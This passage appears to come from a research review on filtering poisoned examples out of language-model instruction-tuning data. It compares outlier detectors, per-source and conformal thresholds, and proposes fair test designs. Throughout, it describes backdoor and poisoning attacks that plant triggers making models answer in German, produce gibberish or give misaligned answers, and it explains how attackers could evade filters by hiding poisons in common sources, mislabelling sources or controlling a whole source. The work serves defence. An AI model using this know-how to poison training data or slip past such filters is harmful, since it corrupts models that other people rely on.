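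CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text. DATE trains on tasks generated from the text, and SIK detects isolated points among embeddings. Furukawa and Oprea ran each detector on the instructions, the responses and the two together. They removed duplicate texts, then flagged the highest-scoring 2% of the rest. That percentage matched the original share of poisoned examples, which a real defender wouldn't know.

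| Detector | F1, instructions | F1, responses | F1, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0.000 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SIK | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.000 |

SIK found no poisons in five of the nine settings. Flagging 2% of the examples at random would give an F1 of about 0.02 if 2% were poisons, so SIK's best result is no better than chance. A language model that judged the quality and safety of each pair did about as badly, with an F1 of 0.024.

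CVDD on the responses did clearly better than chance. With a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 38.8%, it caught about 38 poisons and flagged about 65 clean responses. That would leave roughly 60 poisons in the data, probably enough for the attack to work. From Qwen2.5-14B, Furukawa and Oprea could recover 2.4% of the training questions almost word for word when the data had no poisons, 8.8% when it had 50 and 8.4% when it had 100.

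DATE's result on the instructions is odd, with a recall of 40% but an F1 of only 0.038. These figures would make sense if removing duplicates left only about five distinct poisoned instructions and DATE flagged two of them. In that case, the original 100 poisons must have repeated the same few instructions many times, and counting repeated prompts might have found them more easily than any of the detectors did.

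Furukawa and Oprea attribute the poor results to poisons that resemble ordinary examples from the same subject. That difficulty remains even in a narrow dataset. The experiment can't show whether adding code or chat would make detection worse, because the clean data stayed the same throughout and detection in most settings was already so poor that it had little room to fall.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack on Alpaca-based data still succeeded 30% to 82% of the time after each of four embedding filters was applied. Unless the paper stated otherwise, its datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so the filters may have had no clean majority to compare them against.

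## Setting thresholds per source and comparing with verified data

TraceGuard removed 5% of a set of clean web images when it filtered them alone, but 41% when it filtered them together with other sources. The obvious fix is to compare each example only with others from the same source, as DePA compares a line only with the rest of its file. The defender keeps the same signal but sets a separate threshold for each source.

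### Standard scores within each source

If the clean scores in source $k$ have mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the within-source standard score of an example $z$ is

$$\tilde s(z) = \frac{s(z)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

In the invented dataset, clean chat scores follow $N(0,1)$ and clean code scores follow $N(4,1)$. Removing every example with a standard score above 2.5 within its source sets the threshold at 2.5 for chat and 6.5 for code. The filter then removes 0.62% of the clean examples in each source, instead of 93% of the code.

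What happens to the 500 poisons, whose scores follow $N(4,1)$, depends on where the attacker puts them.

| Share of poisons placed in code | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 60% |
| 10% | 84% | 58% |
| 50% | 47% | 43% |
| 100% | 0.62% | 1% |

The filter works as well as it did before the dataset contained any code, provided all the poisons are in chat. If they are all in code, it catches about 3 of the 500, no better than random removal, because a score of 4 is average for code. Putting the poisons in code might not weaken the attack much, since Wan and colleagues changed a model's behaviour on tasks they had not poisoned.

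The example assumes that a poison gets the same score in either source. That is reasonable if the poison has its own fixed text, but an inserted trigger may instead add to the score of the example it is inserted into. If it added 4 in both sources, poisons in code would follow $N(8,1)$, and the filter would catch 93% of them too.

The defender also has to estimate $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, and poisons distort these estimates most in small sources. If an attacker added 500 poisons with scores drawn from $N(8,1)$ to the 4,950 code examples, the measured mean would rise to 4.37 and the standard deviation to 1.53. The threshold would move from 6.5 to 8.2, and recall would fall from 93% to 43%. Median-based estimates would move less.

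### Conformal p-values

A cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations gives a false positive rate of 0.62% only if the scores follow a bell curve, which perplexity often does not. A conformal p-value needs no such assumption. The defender takes $n$ clean reference examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from the same source and computes

$$p(z) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(z_i) \ge s(z)\}}{n+1}.$$

The filter removes $z$ if $p(z) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest false positive rate the defender will accept. If $z$ is clean and comes from the same distribution as the references, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The chance of removing it is therefore at most $\alpha$, however the scores are distributed. This guarantee covers false positives and not recall, so it holds even for a useless score. It requires clean references that the defender did not use to train the scoring model.

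The guarantee also holds only on average over possible reference sets, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. With 99 references and $\alpha = 0.01$, the filter removes any example that scores above all 99, so it removes too many clean examples if none of the references happens to score high. The true false positive rate exceeds 2% for about 14% of reference sets. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of reference sets, though these sometimes miss more outliers.

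They also prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to handle many tests at once, works with ordinary conformal p-values. It sorts the $m$ examples by p-value and removes the first $k$, for the largest $k$ with

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{qk}{m}.$$

On average, at most a share $q$ of the removed examples are then clean, so choosing $q$ sets a target for precision. In the invented dataset before code is added, $q = 10\%$ would give a precision of about 90% and a recall of about 81%. But this would require p-values as low as about 0.0009, which takes about 1,100 clean references, and rarer poisons would require more.

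References drawn from the whole mixture would again let false positives concentrate in one source. If code were a tenth of the data, a filter could wrongly remove 10% of the code and nothing else, and still have an overall false positive rate of 1%. The group-wise version, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls Mondrian, compares each example only with references from its own group, so the limit on false positives holds within every group.

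### The number of references

With $n$ references, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a threshold of 0.01 requires at least 99 references per source. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) checked 50 random references on six image datasets and kept only the clean ones. With so few references, the filter caught no outliers at a threshold of 0.01.

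Finer groups make the comparison fairer but leave fewer verified clean examples in each group. Suppose a defender has 2,000 such examples, divides them evenly among the groups, and uses the strictest threshold that can still flag anything. The last column shows how many clean examples the defender should expect to remove from a dataset the size of the Tulu 3 mixture.

| Groups | References per group | Smallest p-value | Clean examples removed |
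|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0005 | 470 |
| 19 | 105 | 0.0094 | 8,900 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.048 | 45,000 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.20 | 188,000 |

Some sources are too small to supply enough reference examples. Tulu 3 has only 24 distinct hardcoded prompts, so even if all of them served as references, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.04, and reading the prompts would be easier than testing them.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) moves the threshold for each group of survey respondents towards the overall one, and moves it further when the group is small. For a source with unusual scores, this moves the threshold away from the value that gives the intended false positive rate. In the invented dataset, the pooled threshold with a false positive rate of 0.62% is about 5.5, while the code threshold is 6.5. If the code threshold moved halfway, to 6.0, the filter would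 remove 2.3% of the clean code, nearly four times the intended rate.

### Source labels and wholly poisoned sources

Per-source thresholds are only as reliable as the source labels. An attacker who can label a chat example as code raises its threshold from 2.5 to 6.5 without changing its text. The labels should therefore come from the defender's own records or classifier, not from a field that contributors fill in.

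Accurate labels do not help if an attacker controls a whole source. If the defender draws the references from that source, the poisons are typical of their group, and a threshold of 0.01 removes about 1% of them. The attack Sun and colleagues audited is similar, because every poison belongs to a task absent from the clean data. In their largest attacks, the poisoned task has 50 examples, as many as each clean task, so its size isn't suspicious either.

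The defender could compare whole sources with one another. The algorithm in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) accepts a source if it is close enough to at least half of the others. Like ProtegoFed, it could reject an honest source of unusual data, such as the only source of tables in an instruction mixture. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) instead gives more weight to sources that resemble a small trusted dataset. This method doesn't need an honest majority, but it would give the table source little weight unless the trusted dataset included tables.

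### Groups without labels

When a dataset has no source labels, a defender can cluster the examples and treat each cluster as a source. However, the poisons may form their own cluster, where they would no longer be outliers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues rely on poisons clustering this way in RFTC. Coarser clusters would keep the poisons among clean examples, but would also mix different kinds of clean examples.

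Using a classifier to assign examples to known groups has a different weakness, which is that outliers can be harder to detect in some groups than in others. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) illustrates this with astronomical spectra. Its method predicts each object's class and computes a p-value within that class. At a threshold of 0.025, it detected 91.9% of the unfamiliar objects that the classifier had labelled cataclysmic variables, a type of binary star, and all of those given other labels. The classifier had also put most of the misclassified objects of three other types in the cataclysmic variable class. In instruction data, a catch-all category such as general chat could have the same problem.

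Another option is to do without groups and compare each example with its nearest neighbours. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tried this on images with captions from the web, which have no class labels. One of their scores is the simplified local outlier factor,

$$\text{SLOF}_k(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \text{NN}_k(z)} \frac{d_k(z)}{d_k(o)},$$

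where $\text{NN}_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $z$ and $d_k$ is the distance from an example to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. As in a standard score, differences in spread between sources cancel.

Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images had much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones. Local scores detected the poisoned images with high accuracy, while several detectors designed for labelled images could fail. Cleaning a dataset of millions of pairs took 15 minutes on four GPUs. In CC3M, one of the sources in the TraceGuard test, the detector also found a backdoor that nobody had planted.

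This is encouraging, because web images are varied and the poisons can be as rare as 0.01% of the data. But a local score can miss outliers that form a cluster, as it did in Ding and colleagues' simulations. With $k = 20$, each of 30 nearly identical poisoned responses would have 20 close neighbours among the others and would score about 1, like an ordinary clean example. A local score would therefore miss the tight groups that RFTC looks for.

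### Per-source filtering in ordinary data curation

Developers already use separate thresholds to select good training data. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company sorted web pages into mathematics, code, other science and engineering, English and non-English text, then filtered each category separately. To see what a single filter would have done, the company applied a widely used set of rules to the technical pages it had kept. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in each technical category, or 13% of all the unique text in the final mixture. These figures show how much the filtering results differ, but they don't measure how much worse the model would have been with a single filter.

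The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a quality threshold for each domain, with looser ones for fields that consist mostly of rare knowledge. *FineWeb2* (2025) compares English filter thresholds with thresholds adapted to each language, including one method based on the mean and standard deviation. Some combinations would have removed over 75% of the data in at least one language, so adapting the threshold doesn't guarantee a sensible result. For instruction data, *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) rescales influence scores to make them comparable across tasks, then favours tasks that are underrepresented in the selection.

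These results support the claim that per-source thresholds protect clean data, but they provide little evidence about how well such thresholds catch poisoned examples. There appears to be no published test of per-source thresholds on a poisoned instruction mixture. A looser threshold for rare knowledge would also make it easier to hide poisoned examples in that data.

### SAGE

Thresholds based on clean references treat anything unusual as suspect. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) adds a few confirmed poisons so the filter can look for examples that resemble them. For CIFAR-10, the paper assumes an expert has verified 22 training images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisons.

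SAGE turns every image into an embedding with a model trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. Training rewards the model for placing images of the same class close together. The estimated probability that image $i$ is poisoned is then a weighted vote of the verified set $G$:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}},$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image, $\text{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest images dominate. SAGE removes the image if $\hat g_i \ge 0.5$. It fits nothing to the 22 images, which are too few to train a classifier.

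Han and colleagues tested three attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger. Each attack altered 500 of the 50,000 training images but left their labels correct. SAGE detected 480 to 500 of the poisons on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total, so its precision was roughly 50% to 65%. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE detected only 126 of 250 poisons, but the success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

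They also tested four backdoor attacks, each poisoning 10% of one class. Activation clustering and SPECTRE examine one class at a time, so the results show how well such filters work against correctly labeled poisons. The table gives attack success rates after retraining.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
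| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Comparing examples within a class was enough against Narcissus but did little against some other attacks, even though the class labels were reliable. SAGE was more consistent, but it was given two confirmed poisons from the attack it was meant to detect. A defender who has no confirmed poisons, or whose dataset also contains poisons from an unrelated attack, can't expect the same results. Han and colleagues also point out that an attacker could make the poisons less alike.

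SAGE works only on images. A related filter for text, *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), compares a model's internal representations of training examples with those of safe and unsafe reference sets. It looks for ordinary data that weakens a model's safety training, not for planted examples. *DataShield* (2026) tested this kind of filter on 10,000 examples from Alpaca and Dolly, another instruction dataset, and removed the riskiest 20%. Representation-based filters protected models better than the alternatives, but not fully. In one case, fine-tuning a model on filtered Dolly data still raised the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests from 12.75% to 60%.

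### Poisons in the trusted set

Some defences depend heavily on verified data, and verification can fail. Han and colleagues report that five earlier defences failed when less than 1% of their trusted set was poisoned. The finding comes from *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), where the measurements are more varied than Han and colleagues' summary of them.

| Defence | Poisons in the trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | Poisoned trusted set |
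|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | 1 of 100 | Poisons found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC for spotting backdoored models | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Model accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

Only I-BAU had less than 1% poisons in its trusted set. The Frequency Detector and MNTD had exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse had 3%, and MW-Net had 20% and lost about nine points of accuracy. A single bad image among 100 made the Frequency Detector useless. One detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) was less fragile, with an AUROC of 0.984 with a clean trusted set, 0.979 with 1% poisons and 0.931 with 5%.

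Conformal p-values also degrade gradually as outliers contaminate the references. High-scoring outliers there raise every example's p-value, so the filter removes fewer clean examples and fewer outliers. Bashari and colleagues measured this on their six image datasets with a target false positive rate of 1%. The last two columns, calculated from their averages, compare the number of outliers caught with the number caught using only clean references.

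| Outliers among the references | Actual false positive rate | Caught without checking | Caught after checking 50 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 86% | 100% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 65% | 98% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 51% | 91% |

Bashari and colleagues checked the 50 references with the highest scores and removed only the ones that turned out to be outliers. This was a much better use of 50 labels than building a small clean set. Deleting the highest-scoring references without checking them was unsafe because it raised the false positive rate to as much as 3.6%.

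Their analysis excludes outliers that an adversary designs. If poisons score lower than clean examples, as fluent ones can on perplexity, poisons among the references make the filter remove too many clean examples, and checking the highest-scoring examples won't find the poisons. Human checkers can also miss poisons. In a study by Zeng and colleagues, cited by Han and colleagues, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. Slanted text may be just as hard to spot, since Yan and colleagues needed outside references to recognise theirs.

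### How many examples to verify

For p-values of 0.01, each source needs at least 99 clean references, so the 19 sources of the Tulu 3 mixture need at least 1,881. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 157 hours, which is feasible for a company that trains language models. But some sources contain more than one kind of data. Aya covers many languages, and WildChat contains whatever its users asked for. If the mixture had 200 kinds of example, the minimum would be 19,800 references.

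At two clean examples per class, SAGE would need only 400 for 200 kinds of instruction. Coverage seems to matter more than the total. When Han and colleagues picked the clean images at random instead of evenly across the ten classes, SAGE removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. Random picking would be worse in a mixture with tiny sources, since a defender would have to draw about 11,700 examples from Tulu 3 to have a 95% chance of including one hardcoded prompt. Two examples are also less likely to represent a broad kind of instruction, such as requests for advice, than an image class such as frogs.

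Adding clean examples also shifts SAGE's vote toward keeping a candidate. Suppose a candidate is equally similar to every clean example. With 20 clean images and $\tau$ at about 13, as in one set of SAGE's tests, SAGE removes the candidate only if it is more similar to the two poisons than to the clean images by at least 0.18. With 400 clean examples, the gap has to be 0.41, so SAGE would miss more poisons unless the defender also verified more of them or gave the two groups equal weight.

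## How to test a filter fairly on single-source and mixed data

No experiment has yet run one instruction-data filter on the same poisoned examples while changing only the clean examples around them. This would need suitable datasets and controls, but no new methods.

### Four clean datasets of the same size

A researcher could build four datasets of 50,000 examples. Each would contain 49,500 clean examples and the same 500 poisoned ones, made from Alpaca examples. The model, filter and training settings would be the same for all four.

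| Dataset | Fixed clean examples | Other 44,500 clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 5,000 from Alpaca | Alpaca |
| Two sources | the same 5,000 | half Alpaca, half code |
| Four sources | the same 5,000 | equal parts Alpaca, code, mathematics and safety |
| Twenty sources | the same 5,000 | the 19 sources of the Tulu 3 mixture, in their usual proportions |

If the filter does worse on two sources than on one, the cause could be the mixing or the filter's poor handling of code. Running it on code alone would show which. A filter that removes 5% of the code when run on code alone, but 40% of the same code in the mixture, is doing worse because of the mixing.

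Each dataset also needs a poison-free version, with 500 more clean examples in place of the poisons. Running the filter on this version shows how much it deletes when there are no poisons to find, which Zhao and colleagues measured for three filters. A model trained on this version also gives the baseline for the attack success rate, which was as high as 33% in one of Kim and Lee's tests.

Tests should place poisons in a common source in some runs and a rare one in others, while keeping their text the same. Moving poisons from code to questions about tables would change both the text and the rarity, so the researcher builds two sets with the same trigger and response, one from code and one from table questions. The researcher tests each set in a mixture with a lot of code and few table questions, then in one with the proportions reversed. The effect of rarity is the change in each set's results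 between the two mixtures.

The last control is random removal. If the filter removes 2,500 examples, another model should train on the dataset minus 2,500 random ones. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, a loss filter caught 48% of the poisons but deleted half of the data, and random removal of that size would catch about half of the poisons on average. A stricter control removes as many random examples from each source as the filter did. This separates the effect of the filter's choice of examples within each source from the effect of changing the mixture's proportions.

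Four datasets, four treatments (no removal, the filter and both kinds of random removal) and three random seeds make 48 training runs per filter, not counting the poison-free and rare-source versions. A researcher can usually calculate recall and false positive rates from the scores alone, and so could measure them on many more mixtures than the attack success rate.

### Changing the clean data also changes the attack

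The main confound is that the same poisons may have a stronger effect in one dataset than in another, even without a filter. The amount of clean data often matters little. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

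Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples before a trigger made it switch to German more than 80% of the time. The formula they fitted to these results implies that a dataset 100 times as large needs only about five more poisoned examples, though they caution that other formulas could fit as well.

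These experiments varied the amount of clean data but not its variety. In similar tests on Llama-3.1-8B, every dataset also contained equal numbers of poisons and harmful questions with refusals, so the poisons always had clean counterparts. The near-constant number of poisons may also not extend to harder behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poison, a trigger for a more complex behaviour worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. When 0.01% or less was poison, it did so on at most 1.4% of prompts.

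Clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisons, which were number lists addressed to a user called Michael. Such lists can make a model answer in German when a prompt contains that name. The model never did so when trained on the poisons alone, but it answered in German 72.0% of the time when 100,000 clean number lists were added. Training on the poisons alone for as many steps still gave 0%, so the longer training does not explain the difference. Adding clean data to 15,000 poisons raised the rate for Gemma-3-4b-it from 0% to 98.7%.

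Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the share of poisons. Qwen3-8B's rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisons and was zero with no poisons and with only poisons. Their explanation is that poisons alone don't show whether the behaviour is tied to the task or to the name, while clean examples of the same task without the name show that it is tied to the name.

They express this in a simple regression model. With $n_p$ poisons and $n_c$ clean examples, the strength of the behaviour, as a fraction of its maximum, is

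$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $q$ is 1 if the clean tasks match the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisons among 25,000 clean examples have a strength of 0.74 at $q=1$, 0.53 at $q=0.1$ and 0.03 at $q=0$. The formula is a hypothesis, but it suggests that replacing matching clean data with other sources could weaken an attack considerably.

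Clarke and colleagues measured this directly with a different poison, which can make Qwen3-8B give misaligned (roughly, harmful or hostile) answers under a certain system prompt. They kept 20% of the 970 examples poisoned and changed the source of the clean data.

| Clean data | Misaligned answers with the trigger |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| Alpaca | 9.7% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 8.8% |
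| Open-Platypus (science and logic) | 7.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.0% |
| None, only poisons | 6.7% |

A filter that removed nothing would leave a rate of 15.7% in one dataset and 6.0% in another. Someone who compared only these two numbers might conclude that the filter works better on mathematics.

Mixing had a similar effect in the German experiment. With 10,000 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean number lists, the rate was 33.6%. Replacing half of the clean lists with Alpaca prompts lowered it to 28.4% when the original model wrote the answers and to 10.4% when the answers came from Alpaca. Replacing all of the clean lists lowered it to 0%. The proposed datasets therefore share 5,000 clean Alpaca examples. This should reduce the confound but won't remove it, so the researcher still has to measure the attack without a filter in every dataset.

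A filter's false positives can weaken an attack in the same way. If a filter kept the 5,000 German poisons and deleted all 100,000 clean lists, its recall would be 0% and its false positive rate 100%, yet the attack success rate would fall from 72.0% to 0%. Random removal within each source would reveal less extreme cases.

These poisons are unusual, and Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, mostly by training a small set of added parameters. A crude trigger with a fixed response may depend much less on the clean data.

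### Poison count, poison rate and poisons per batch

Models train on small groups of examples called batches, with one update per batch. At a poison rate of $\varepsilon$, a batch of $B$ examples contains $B\varepsilon$ poisons on average. In the proposed datasets, 500 poisons are 1% of the examples, so a batch of 128 contains an average of 1.28 poisons.

Clarke and colleagues found that too much clean data weakened the German behaviour when there were few poisoned examples. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with 500 poisoned examples and a batch size of 128.

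| Clean examples | Poison rate | Poisons per batch | Highest rate of German answers in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2.0% | 2.51 | 10%, 24% |
| 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.27 | 16%, 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.64 | 0%, 6% |
| 200,000 | 0.25% | 0.32 | 0%, 2% |

The count is the same in every row, so it can't explain the decline. The poison rate doesn't fully explain the results either. With 500 poisons and 100,000 clean examples, batches of 16, 32 or 64 gave 0% in all nine runs, while batches of 256 gave 24%, 2% and 24%. There is no fixed minimum number of poisons per batch, because 1,500 poisons among 400,000 clean examples still gave 42% to 62%, with an average of 0.48 poisons per batch. Packing more poisons into each poisoned batch can also weaken an attack. When Souly and colleagues did this, the model had to be trained on more poisons in total for the attack to work, perhaps because it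 made fewer separate updates on poisoned data.

Other training settings matter too. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, cutting the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a sixteenth raised the number of poisons needed from 20 to 90. Results also vary widely by chance. Clarke and colleagues report three results for the same setting (500 poisons, 100,000 clean examples and batches of 128), with average highest rates of about 21%, 10% and 3%. Three seeds may therefore be too few when an attack barely works.

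The poison rate may be the more useful number when the concern is general damage to a model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the poison rate. They used larger shares of poison than most backdoor studies and did not test triggers.

A paper should therefore report the poison count, the poison rate and the average number of poisons per batch separately. Many papers give only a percentage, and the recording sheet of *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also has a field for a percentage. A rate of 1% could mean 50 poisons in a dataset of 5,000 or about 9,400 in the Tulu 3 mixture. Filtering changes all three numbers. A filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would leave the proposed datasets with 50 poisons, a rate of 0.11%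 and 0.14 poisons per batch of 128.

### Precision when poisons are rare

Precision falls as poisoned examples become rarer, even for a filter with 99% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The table shows what such a filter removes from 100,000 examples.

| Poison rate | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,900 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1% | 990 | 4,950 | 17% |
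| 0.1% | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |

Reaching 50% precision at the lowest rate would require a false positive rate of about 0.1%, fifty times lower. Even 5% can be hard to guarantee. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used 50 clean prompts to set a detector's threshold for a 5% false positive rate, then measured rates of 5.2% to 7.6% on new clean prompts.

The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the poisons are. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) shows a detector that looks excellent on the ROC curve but has low precision when there is one attack per 100 normal examples. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends plotting precision against recall for such imbalanced data.

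Precision also depends on which clean examples the filter has to distinguish from poisoned ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 whose precision was 7.6% when 2% of the cases were attacks and 0.4% when 0.1% were. The detector flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones, so the mix of harmless cases mattered as much as the rarity of attacks. Many stock refusals in an instruction mixture could lower a filter's precision in the same way.

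A researcher can calculate precision at other poison rates from recall and the false positive rate, but only if both stay constant. GraCeFul's false positive rate did not. It removed almost no clean examples when 10% of the data was poisoned, but up to 48% of them when none was. Filters therefore need to be tested at low poison rates, provided the attack still works at those rates. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) mostly used a poison rate of 50%, and at 0.1% its attacks failed completely, so there was no recall to measure.

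### Results by source and after retraining

A paper should give the false positive rate separately for each source. Small sources need repeated samples. In the twenty-source dataset, for example, Tulu 3's hardcoded prompts would supply only about 11 examples, far too few to estimate a rate.

A researcher can compare filters that remove different amounts by giving them the same removal budget. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) does this by removing each method's top 100 examples and retraining. In the proposed datasets, a budget of 5% would remove 2,500 examples. Random removal would catch about 25 of the 500 poisons, and a perfect ranking would catch all 500 with a precision of only 20%. The researcher should fix any threshold before seeing which examples are poisons, because choosing it on the test data inflates results,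 as Arp and colleagues warn.

After retraining, the share of the attack's effect that the filter removed is

$$\frac{A_0 - A_f}{A_0 - A_c},$$

where $A_0$ is the attack success rate without a filter, $A_f$ the rate with it and $A_c$ the rate for a model trained without poisons. This makes datasets with different attack strengths easier to compare. If $A_0$ and $A_c$ are nearly equal, the attack failed, and the ratio means nothing.

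The retrained models should also be tested separately on code, mathematics, chat and safety, and again compared with models retrained after random removal. If deleting 2,500 random examples lowers the mathematics score by one point and filtering lowers it by six, the other five points come from the filter's choice of examples.

Arp and colleagues also recommend comparing complex methods with simple ones. For instruction data, these could include removing the longest responses or near-duplicates.

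### How often published tests meet these conditions

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveys 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine conferences. Most are about image classifiers, so the survey's figures are only a rough guide to work on instruction data.

- About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a much more varied dataset.
- Most papers do not discuss what the defence does when there is no attack.
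- The most common poison rates were 1% and 5%. About 5% of papers tested 0.5%, and 10% tested 20%.
- About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.
- About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on images. Many defences that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet-1K, and some lowered accuracy even without an attack. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate after the spectral signatures defence averaged 41.4% at a poison rate of 0.5% and 95.3% at 20%. Across ten runs of one attack, the success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. The experiments used each defence's default settings, so the results probably understate what the defences could achieve with careful tuning.

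Testing a filter on several datasets separately differs from testing it on a mixture of them. Abad and colleagues did not record whether each paper in their survey changed the clean data while keeping the poisons fixed, so the survey does not show how rare that comparison is.
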